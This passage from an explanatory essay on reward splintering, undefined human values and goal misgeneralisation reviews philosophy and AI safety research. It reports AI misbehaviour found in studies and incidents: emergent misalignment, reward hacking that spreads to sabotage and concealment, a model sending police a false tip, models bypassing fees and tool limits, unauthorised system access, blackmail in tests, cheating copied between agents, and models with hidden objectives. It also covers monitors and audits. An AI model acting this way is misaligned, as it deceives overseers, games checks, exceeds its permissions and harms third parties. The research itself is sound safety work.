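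The theorem is also limited by its assumption that both agents make the same predictions. A new model often matters because it corrects the old model's predictions. The van der Waals equation, for example, improved on the ideal gas law by predicting different pressures. The theorem can still apply to quantities on which the old and new models agree.

### Asking or becoming cautious

Armstrong proposes that a system should ask for help or become more cautious when its reward splinters. He argues that existing cautious methods, such as planning for the worst case, have no good way to decide how cautious to be at any given time, and that splintering would provide one. A robot could work normally while all the refactorings agree, and slow down when a furry red cube makes them disagree.

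The system would need a measure of how much the disagreement matters. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives more weight to reward functions that are simple and close to the labels. It then compares what the system could achieve by maximising each function separately with what it could achieve by maximising their weighted average. If Vᵢ(π) is the expected reward of policy π under function i, and wᵢ is that function's weight, this can be written as

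D = Σᵢ wᵢ maxπ Vᵢ(π) − maxπ Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(π)

Suppose a factory can make either 100 red eggs or 100 blue cubes, and "count red" and "count cubes" have equal weight. Either function alone can reach 100, but no plan averages more than 50 across the two, so D is 50. If the factory can also make 90 red cubes, D falls to 10. If it can make 100 red cubes, D is zero and the robot doesn't need to ask, even though the two functions still disagree about red eggs. The measure also ignores harmless differences such as reward shaping.

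However, D is an average, so it can be small when the goals differ only in rare situations. A conflict that occurs once in a million episodes and loses 10,000 points adds only 0.01 per episode. The threshold for asking would have to be very low to catch it, and the system might then ask about many trivial conflicts. D also depends on the scale of each reward function, which the labels may not determine for new situations. And the system can compare only the refactorings it has generated, so it still has to find the right hypothesis.

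Armstrong also suggests a form of caution that doesn't require a list of rival rewards. The system would add a penalty, based on log Q(e), for environments that were improbable in training. This would discourage it from replacing people with happy-looking robots, because no one in the training data was a robot. But the penalty depends only on how rare something was in training, regardless of whether it matters. If one training journey in a thousand used a red taxi and one in a thousand injured a passenger, each would get the same penalty, ln 0.001 or about −6.9. Armstrong thinks the basic version is almost certainly too restrictive to use. He proposes letting designers name features that may change freely, such as the date or the colour of the taxi, though each exemption adds another chance of error.

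Asking people works best when the goal is unclear to the system but clear to them. If a robot is supposed to put one Lego block on top of another but flips the block over instead, anyone can tell it that this doesn't count. Armstrong distinguishes this from cases where people's own preferences are underdefined. More feedback solves the first problem, but when preferences are underdefined, a person's answer may depend on how the system asks.

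*Reward splintering for AI design* describes how a system could manipulate the people it asks for guidance. Suppose it can predict that one question will lead people to endorse one reward function and another question will lead them to endorse a different one. By choosing the question, it would in effect choose its own goal and get people to approve it. The essay suggests training the system on examples of manipulative and honest questions. But the concept "manipulative" can also splinter, and a capable enough system might find two questions that both count as honest and still lead to opposite answers. The essay accepts that in such cases people could teach the system nothing more, and it would have to use its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

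## Whether human values have an intended extension to new cases

Armstrong points out that some of the preferences a system asks about may be undefined, not just poorly expressed. A person can still answer, but the answer then creates a preference instead of revealing one.

Happiness is one of Armstrong's examples. Happy people today usually have friends, good health, a sense of identity and memories that connect one day to the next. Armstrong thinks there is no answer to whether someone without a sense of identity or any continuity of experience would be happy. People will have to choose whether such features belong to "happiness" or to some other concept. Some choices are still clearly better than others, and he is confident that statues of happy people shouldn't count as happy.

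In the interview with AXRP, he described three more cases:

- **Temperature.** The old idea of hot and cold has two modern descendants, a physical quantity and a feeling. A metal bench and a wooden bench in the same cool room have the same temperature, but the metal one feels colder.
- **Legal equality.** The American founders wrote that "all men are created equal", and later generations extended the idea to votes for women. Armstrong sees a fairly straight line from one to the other, although the result seems to contradict what the founders intended.
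- **Human rights.** These are fairly easy to apply because the line between humans and other animals is clear. They would be harder to apply if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with different abilities and perhaps different values.

### What could make one extension correct

Moral realists think some things matter regardless of what anyone believes. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a strong version, which holds that there are normative facts over and above the facts about the natural world, and that moral judgements are true only if such facts exist. On this view, the question about Neanderthals would have a right answer even if nobody had ever considered it. But it is hard to explain why people's moral beliefs would match these facts, and a system that asked people would learn only their beliefs. Armstrong points out that the dispute makes little practical difference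 for now, because neither the realists, who hope to discover a moral system, nor their opponents, who hope to construct one, have one that an engineer could program.

A second view is that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value, such as a version with full information and unlimited time to think. This allows people to be wrong about their own values even if there are no facts beyond the natural world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once treated this view as his best guess, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to build vast arrays of tiny mirrored machines for reasons the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, which the galaxy-sized one says would be a terrible mistake. The larger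 mind may have seen something precious, or the process that produced it may have gone wrong. Carlsmith can't find out which by checking the larger mind's values against the correct ones, because the process is supposed to define what the correct values are.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the idealisation process. One is to find a neutral standard, such as full information, but the order in which someone learns things could affect what they end up valuing. Another is to use whatever process the person now favours, but people can be as undecided about that as about their values, like a group that can't agree on a voting system and tries to settle it by voting. The third is to let the idealised person choose, which is circular and also too easy to satisfy, since brainwashing could produce someone who approves of having been brainwashed. Carlsmith still expects his plausible idealised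 selves to agree on some things, such as not devoting their resources to eating bricks. Idealisation could therefore rule out many bad extensions and leave several acceptable ones.

#### Past use

Perhaps what people have meant all along determines how their values extend to new cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, common sense holds that what we meant by a word in the past determines how to use it correctly in the future. Saul Kripke found a challenge to this view in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below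 57 and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both meanings. Recalling a general rule doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule in the same way. Considering what the person would say if asked doesn't help either, because some numbers are too large for any human brain to add, and people's habits include mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If habits determined meaning, this person would mean something else by "plus" and the answer would be right, though we want to call it an error.

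This is inductive ambiguity about meaning itself, and it resembles the problem of "grue". Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a person settles whether they mean addition, but allows others to say they do if their answers agree with the community's often enough. The philosopher George Wilson concludes instead that what people mean by a word gets settled only over time. A system that asks questions can rely on the community's agreement for 68 + 57, because practically everyone will answer 125. People may not agree in this way about Neanderthals. The sceptic's argument can't explain this difference, since it casts the same doubt on both cases.

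#### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a narrower account of why some cases are unsettled. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that, for Waismann, a term has "open texture" if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor any other fact determines whether the term applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. "Mother" is a more realistic example. If one woman provides the egg, another carries the child and a third raises it, there is no point in asking which is the real mother.

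Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make "tall" precise by choosing a height, such as 1.835 metres, but no definition of "mother" can anticipate every future technology. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. That distinction matters here because further investigation could help if people don't know whether the giant creature is a cat, but it won't be enough if the word "cat" has no settled application to it.

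The legal philosopher Hart (1958) defended a similar view of rules in *Positivism and the separation of law and morals*, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. According to Schauer (2008) in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart thought that rules have a core of clear applications and a surrounding "penumbra" of uncertainty. A car is in the core, and a toy car might be in the penumbra. Lon Fuller responded with the example of a working truck that serves as a memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Schauer reports that Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule covered this one without considering the rule's purpose. If Fuller was right, a system that relies only on a rule's words can't be sure of following the rule, even where the words seem clear.

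#### Natural kinds

Facts about the world may determine how some concepts apply to new cases. Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word like "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of ordinary samples. Scientists can then discover that this nature is an atomic number, and so settle cases that earlier speakers never considered. David Lewis proposed more generally that when several meanings fit people's use of a word, the more natural one is a better candidate. On this view, "plus" means addition because addition is more natural than "quaddition". Lewis's proposal would also give some content to Armstrong's requirement that an extension of a reward function be "natural".

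But which categories are natural may depend on what people are doing. Shapiro and Roberts observe that a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist has more reason to group them with oranges. In *What's a good ontology?*, srconstantin (2015) argues that there are checkable facts about how good a concept is, but only relative to a goal. If so, a system can't always use natural categories to find out what people want, because it may need to know what they want before it can choose the categories.

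#### The three cases compared

| Source of the answer | Temperature | Votes for women | Rights for Neanderthals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral facts | No direct answer about the word | Had a right answer even in 1776 | Have a right answer, perhaps unknown |
| Idealised preferences | Depends on why the person cares about heat | Depends on what the founders would have concluded with more information and thought | Idealised people may disagree |
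| Past use and agreement | Past use fits both meanings | Early use points to men only, but agreement later changed | No existing agreement |
| Open texture | Unsettled until people separate the two meanings | Unsettled if "men" could mean all people | Unsettled |
| Natural kinds | Favour the physical quantity | Little help | Biology may separate the species, but not decide who has rights |

Temperature is the easiest case for a system that asks questions. The word has two possible extensions, but the preference behind it is clear. Someone who wants a comfortable room probably cares about how warm it feels, while someone melting steel cares about the physical quantity, and either could say so if asked.

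The answer a system gets about legal equality depends on when it asks. If it had asked the founders whether women should vote, most would presumably have said no, and a KWIK learner would have permanently deleted the hypothesis that later generations accepted. Armstrong also thinks that people's feelings about equality support many different judgments, so a storyteller can make almost any behaviour seem fair or unfair. Legal equality organised some of these feelings and left out others. If people discarded the concept and started again from the same feelings, they might build something quite different, so the success of this extension doesn't show that it was the only one available.

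Neanderthals are an even harder case because none of the five views gives a usable answer. Armstrong suggests either drawing the boundary of human rights widely enough to include such groups, or not creating cases that would undermine that boundary. The second option could apply to chimpanzees that someone plans to make more intelligent, but it offers no acceptable way to treat a population that already exists.

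### Learning concepts without learning values

One way to avoid these difficulties would be to teach a system only factual concepts and let people make the value judgements. This is part of the appeal of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a research programme that aims to get AI systems to report truthfully what they know. A system might predict the results of a plan to protect a diamond, for example, and tell people whether the diamond would still be there. They could then decide whether to go ahead. Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, argues that this separation fails in unfamiliar situations:

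1. The system learns people's concepts from factual questions with known answers, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"
2. Some plans lead to situations so strange that these concepts break down.
3. People then revise their concepts, and how they do so depends on their values.
4. The training data deliberately leaves out those values.
5. The system therefore can't learn from this data how people would extend their concepts.

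Alex Flint, whose conversations with Miles contributed to the argument, gives an example from a paragliding event. The organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose according to their goals. The visitor belonged with the unlicensed pilots if they cared only about obeying the law, and with the licensed pilots if they cared only about skill.

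One reader replied that all the earlier pilots had presumably been both licensed and experienced, or neither. A system could notice that the visitor has only one of these features and decline to classify the visitor, which is what ambiguity detection is meant to do. The system only needs to recognise that the organisers have a choice to make, not predict what they will choose. Miles's argument is therefore a stronger objection to extending concepts automatically than to detecting when they need extending.

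The third premise also applies to some concepts more than others. When chemists began to define gold by its atomic number, they had the fairly narrow purpose of explaining how substances behave, and a system could perhaps have predicted the change from the science alone. It would be much less likely to predict what people would decide about Neanderthals. The fourth premise may be slightly too strong, because people's factual concepts reflect what they care about. For example, the organisers' records would show that they cared enough to track licences, but not whether they did so for legal reasons or for safety.

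### Could a safe method extend a concept without limit?

Flint and colleagues tried to turn this suspicion into a proof. They considered a method that learns to answer a yes-or-no question from an "easy set" of cases, which people can judge without error. It has to meet two requirements:

- **Safety:** it never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no".
- **Generalisation:** it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

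The second requirement is stronger than it seems. Any new "yes" must be correct, so the developers can add that case to the easy set and train again. The method must then find another new case, and so on. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" in a million cases, and people can recognise 1,000 of them. Even if each round adds only one case, the method will find all the others within 999,000 rounds. This assumes that at every stage the developers can train a predictive model that contains the information needed for the next step.

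Flint and colleagues conclude that such a method probably can't exist. It would eventually apply the concept correctly in situations so unfamiliar that people would have revised the concept based on their values, yet its training data would contain no information about those values. A method could avoid extending the concept too far by detecting when to stop, but they argue that this also requires information about what people value.

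Flint and colleagues illustrate this with a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves within days because the molecules in all food on Earth have the wrong handedness for its body to digest. If a machine did the same to a diamond in a vault, the owner wouldn't care. Moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond is harmless, so the system has to distinguish mirroring from these changes and treat it as harmful to the dog but not to the diamond. Developers could ban mirroring altogether, but Flint and colleagues expect that a similar example would soon turn up.

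The dog is an easier case than the Neanderthals. Once its owner learns that it can't eat, there is little doubt that the operation was a disaster, even if someone insists on calling the dog healthy. The owner had the preference all along, but nobody thought to ask about food.

#### Replies to the argument

Flint and colleagues described their work as early-stage and found no formal impossibility result. Readers raised several objections:

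- **The concept may be undefined in places.** If a machine takes a diamond apart and reassembles it molecule by molecule, there may be no fact about whether it is the same diamond. The system could answer "ambiguous". A planner could then choose plans that clearly keep the diamond safe, just as it could make sure that nobody burns in a volcano without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person.
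- **Repetition adds no information.** Whatever the final round concludes must already follow from the original data and assumptions. If each new label is only 99.9% certain and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them are all correct is about 37%.
- **The definition already excludes ambiguous cases.** The argument covers only questions that have an objective answer in every case under consideration. A method that answers all of them hasn't extended a concept to cases where its meaning is unsettled.
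- **Endless progress may not reach every case.** Suppose a program can judge whether essays of up to 100,000 characters are about astrology. It could handle slightly longer ones by removing a blank space from the end, then two spaces, and so on. It would improve forever without being able to judge an essay with more than 100,000 characters of actual text.

Flint and colleagues accept that repetition can't create information. They think the open question is how much information the original data contains, since the rounds might be steps in working out what that data already implies. They also suggest making labels more reliable by requiring several models to agree. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so their agreement may add little.

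The objection about undefined concepts is the most useful for ambiguity detection. A system doesn't have to know exactly where a concept stops applying if it can stop early and ask. Suppose its training examples include moved and rotated objects but no mirrored ones. If it considers both the hypothesis that mirroring matters and the hypothesis that it doesn't, it will ask about both the dog and the diamond. The question about the diamond is unnecessary but harmless, and a system that knew people's values could skip it. A system without that knowledge can still be safe, provided that it considers the right hypotheses and doesn't ask so often that it becomes useless.

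### What a system can do when there is no answer

A system first needs some evidence that a preference is undefined and not just hard to express. To get it, the system could show people two different but accurate descriptions of the same case. If 80% supported full rights for Neanderthals after reading one description and 40% after the other, the system shouldn't treat either result as what people really want. Stable answers are better evidence of what people want, but they aren't conclusive. The founders might have given the same answer about whether women should vote however anyone phrased the question.

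If people's preferences seem undefined, the system can report that there is a choice to make. Hart wrote that "the thing to do with a moral quandary is not to hide it". He was discussing choices between evils, but the advice also suits a system that could otherwise settle the matter by how it phrases a question. The system could set out the possible extensions and their consequences, and include the option of splitting the concept. Shapiro and Roberts point out that people can deal with a new case by deciding it one way or the other, by letting the word have two meanings, or by inventing terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Rules about mothers could then cover inheritance for one and parental leave for the other.

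The system can also try to avoid unclear cases. This works well when it has many other good plans, as it usually would when protecting a diamond. It works badly when the unclear case already exists or when avoiding it means giving up something important. Refusing to develop a treatment because it might change what counts as a healthy person would also be a choice about health, and the patients who went without it might reasonably object.

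When a decision is unavoidable, the system can leave it to a procedure that people accept as legitimate, such as a court or a vote. But someone still has to decide who takes part. A men-only vote would have been a poor way to decide whether women should vote, and a human vote on the rights of Neanderthals would have the same defect. Carlsmith found the same circularity in idealisation, though he notes that people who disagree about the best procedure can still agree to reject a terrible one. Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for current systems. He expects more capable systems to rely on other methods, such as extending human feedback in an idealised form or combining the possible values cautiously. Either method would also require choosing whose values count and how much.

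The system should record the procedure's result as a decision and keep the rejected extensions. A label can permanently rule out a hypothesis when it reveals an existing preference, but a label that creates a preference records only what a particular group decided at a particular time. Later generations may want to change that decision.

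## Knowing the intended goal and pursuing it

Even when people have settled what they want and a system understands them perfectly, the system may still do something else. Paul Christiano discussed this problem in a comment on Yudkowsky's Arbital page *inductive ambiguity*. He wrote that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could probably work out what was going on in the tank example, since it could predict what a person would say about two rival classifications of a new picture. He therefore thought the difficulty was motivation, not learning from examples. His first instinct was to build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when to ask for clarification.

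One reply objected that a system may have to learn by induction what a "user" is and what a user "wants", so it can't assume it already knows these things when it faces a simpler problem. Suppose a system has the instruction "if two rules fit, follow the one the user would choose". If the same person sat at the keyboard throughout training, "the user" could mean that person or whoever is at the keyboard, so the ambiguity is now about users instead of tanks. A further comment accepted the point and added that easier inferences can guide harder ones, but that developers would have to think carefully about how this works and how far to trust the lowest levels.

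Even if an AI could infer the goal its developers intended, it might not pursue it. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from one station's measurements, and then learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its reward depends on the real weather, its best policy is to ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other readings. If its reward depends on matching the station's report, its best policy is to keep answering "no wind". In both cases, the AI knows that the gauge is broken and could predict that its developers would prefer the estimate.

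### What language models notice and what they ask

The objection about users is weaker for language models. They learn from a huge amount of text about people, requests and misunderstandings before developers train them towards any particular goal. So they don't have to work out what "the user wants" from a few labelled examples, although their idea of it may still fail in unusual cases.

Models are much less reliable at acting on what they understand. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had more than one reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions without that prompt, they nearly always answered. The Claude models asked for clarification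 most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages improved the answers but made clarifying questions even rarer.

The recognition figures overstate how well most models distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones, because these models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Suppose a model correctly identifies 70% of the ambiguous questions and 40% of the clear ones, which is roughly typical of the results without Wikipedia passages. It would flag about 658 questions, of which 61% would be ambiguous, compared with 57.5% if questions were picked at random. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

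Failing to ask is also sometimes reasonable. A wrong guess about *Annie* does very little harm, and a response that named all three actresses would presumably have counted as an answer. The models were also fairly old, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest. Su and Cardie suspect that training taught the models to answer directly because human raters prefer it. They cite earlier findings that chatbots often fail to ask unless a prompt tells them to, which fits Christiano's view that models have the ability but lack the motivation. But a model that can spot an ambiguity when someone points to the question may not notice it unprompted, which would be a failure of attention rather than motivation.

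People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, a 2025 comparison of people and language models, found that people's clarifying questions rarely addressed ambiguous wording directly. In one example, a builder told to do "the same thing" went ahead without checking what that meant, then discovered that much of the work had to be mirrored. Language models sometimes asked a targeted question in such cases. If people often act first and sort out misunderstandings later, a model that imitates them will ask less often than a cautious designer would like.

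Models also tend to notice the wrong kinds of ambiguity. The models Su and Cardie tested attributed ambiguity to several people or things sharing a name more often than people did, and to scope less often. For example, a question about where fighting happened in the First World War is ambiguous in scope because the answer could be a continent or a single battle. Scope is probably the more important kind for an agent, because instructions often don't specify how far a permission or prohibition extends.

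### The same behaviour for a different reason

A model's understanding can also affect which goal it learns. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

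Secure code had no such effect. Nor did the same insecure code when the user asked for it for a benign reason, such as a class on computer security. Several rules could explain the assistant's behaviour in each version:

| Rule | Fits the unexplained flaws? | Fits the flaws requested for a class? | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code, and otherwise behave normally | yes | yes | Normal |
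| Harm the user | yes | poorly | Harmful |
| Give users what they ask for | no | yes | Normal |

The narrow rule in the first row fits both versions, so nothing in the code required the models to learn a broader one. The request changed which broader rule was plausible. Someone who slips flaws into an unsuspecting person's program is likely to be harmful in other ways, while someone who supplies them for a class is just being helpful. A model could respond to this difference only if it recognised the flaws and understood the request. So its understanding didn't protect it from learning a bad goal, and may have enabled it to learn the harmful rule.

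*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different interpretation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. On that view, the model has lost some restraint but hasn't necessarily acquired a new aim. But erosion alone doesn't explain why the reason for the request mattered so much, since the assistant wrote the same code in both versions.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in November 2025 with reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored to get a high score. The company trained an experimental model on real coding environments from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools without being trained to do so. When the researchers changed a line of the training prompt to present the hacks as acceptable, the model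 still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

The rewards were again consistent with two rules. A model that cheats against its developers' wishes acts like one that disregards those wishes in general. If the prompt permits the cheat, the model could also be following instructions.

#### Why asking for the bad behaviour can help

This technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used it on models that learn from flawed examples. When the examples contained code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs, the researchers rewrote the training prompts to ask for such code. The models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the intended skill. Prompts that were better at eliciting the behaviour before training also did more to keep the models from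 learning it.

A simple calculation suggests why. When a model learns from an example, its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that example. Suppose it would write the cheating code 5% of the time after an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time after one that requests it. The loss is 3.00 with the ordinary prompt and 0.11 with the request. Training therefore changes the model much less when the prompt requests cheating, so it pushes the model less toward cheating when nobody asks.

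The developers have to know the rival hypothesis in advance, because the method requires them to request a specific bad behaviour. The method can also leave the unwanted goal in place under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code, always with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". (A system prompt is the standing instructions that precede a conversation.) The models still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a benign one.

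This is a new inductive ambiguity. Because every training example had the same prompt, the examples fit both "be malicious under this exact prompt" and "be malicious under any prompt of roughly this kind". *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a remedy on three open models. The remedy restores the original prompt and trains each model to respond as it would without that prompt. Developers can do this for the prompts they used in training, but paraphrases may also bring back the misaligned behaviour, and nobody can list them all.

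### Unintended actions outside the laboratory

Incidents during 2026 are harder to interpret, because nobody controlled what the models knew or had learned. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

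Claude Haiku 4.5's false homicide tip is a good example of unclear scope. The model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a form telling the police it had seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

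The model may not have thought of a false tip as destructive. Or it may have been able to predict that its developers would object, and sent the tip anyway because that completed the task. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing the same model the page, the instructions and the proposed tip, and asking whether the developers would approve. If it said no, a better understanding of their wishes probably wouldn't have prevented the tip. Models that got around a fee are less likely to have misread what was wanted, since a fee is fairly clear evidence that the owner doesn't want to give the data away. Even in these cases, the model may just have been too intent on finishing its task, and they aren't strong evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

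False beliefs can also produce actions that look like the result of a bad goal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found no other cases as severe.

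Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had enabled internet access on purpose, so a faulty connection can't explain what happened, but the model could still have misjudged what was in scope.

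Case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog come closer to showing a conflict of goals. In some of them, models acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation when a model acts against an instruction the user has given. However, the researchers collected these cases to make abstract threats concrete, so the cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

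Some safeguards work without establishing why a model acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks such an attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a form of abstention that a separate program imposes, so it can work even if the model isn't inclined to ask first.

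### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents can see one another's work. The 17 experiments used six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. The agents worked on programming problems with a defective automated test. They had instructions not to circumvent it, and could report the defect instead, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026). These results come from several of the experiments:

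| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only legitimate work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Cheats that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| A new problem, after an empty record | 32% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", so many of them seem to have been following their teammates' example more than working out the intended goal. An agent that sees an accepted cheat might reasonably conclude that whoever set the task doesn't mind, which would change its beliefs about what people want. But if this were the whole explanation, a "rejected" label should have discouraged copying.

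The experiments show that an agent's apparent goal can depend heavily on its surroundings. A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have seen little cheating in most cases. The tests would have to include teammates who cheat to distinguish the goal "solve the problem" from "do what gets accepted here". The experiments don't show that training had instilled a goal of cheating, because they changed what the agents read and not how developers had trained them.

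Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and spotted the flaw in the test every time, while other models were far more susceptible. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, and warnings from agents that followed the rules limited its spread. Most of the experiments began with a cheat that the researcher had planted, so they are better evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts.

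### Training on reasons as well as rules

If the reason behind a behaviour affects what a model learns from it, developers can try supplying the right reasons. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Anthropic wants the behaviour it does and reserves fixed rules for certain cases where the stakes are especially high.

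Giving the reason for a rule can settle cases that its wording leaves open. A ban on "destructive" submissions may or may not cover a false tip to the police. The ban clearly covers it if the stated reason is that tests shouldn't affect people who never agreed to take part. Similarly, the paragliding organisers could classify the visiting pilot only once they knew what their licence rule was for.

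Some experimental evidence supports this. The models in the cheese experiment generalised according to the explanations they were given. But in Baines and colleagues' trading world, a small share of contrary examples changed the model's choices but not what it endorsed in conversation, so a model can learn to give the right reasons without acting on them.

Models may also pick up unwanted reasons for acting from training text. Anthropic believes that Claude's attempts at blackmail in earlier tests came from internet writing that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company reports that it has eliminated the behaviour in newer models. That is encouraging, but the blackmail tests are now well known, and in later case studies Anthropic found models acting against instructions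 in other ways.

The constitution also says that when Claude's aims conflict, it should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because training may have left current models with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. If Claude learns this priority, its other goals don't have to be exactly right, since people can still correct them. But training has to instil this priority too, and a model that instead learned "don't undermine oversight when someone might notice" would behave the same way in every case that the developers can see.

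### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Developers can also examine the trained model to find out which goal it learned. To test whether this works, researchers need a model whose hidden goal they already know. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) created one by first training a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model was then trained to exploit some of these errors. It also began to exploit errors it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models and not just a set of habits.

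Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its internal parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Four teams are too few for a precise comparison, but the result is consistent with Friedl and colleagues' theorem that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty. Outside auditors may therefore need much more access than ordinary users have.

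Automated audits are cheaper but less reliable. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. An automated auditor also appears in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, which argues that the company's models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. At detection rates like these, an audit that finds nothing is fairly weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If the chance of a hidden objective was 10% before the audit, and the audit detects such objectives 42% of the time with no false alarms, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 6%.

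The planted objective was probably easier to find than a natural one would be. The training data contained documents that described the reward models' errors, so a team that searched it could find the explanation written out. A goal that arises by accident, as in the insecure-code experiments, may have no such documents behind it. It may also vary with context. A model that is helpful under one system prompt and malicious under another, or honest alone and dishonest among cheating teammates, has no single objective to name, so an auditor would have to work out which conditions produce which behaviour.
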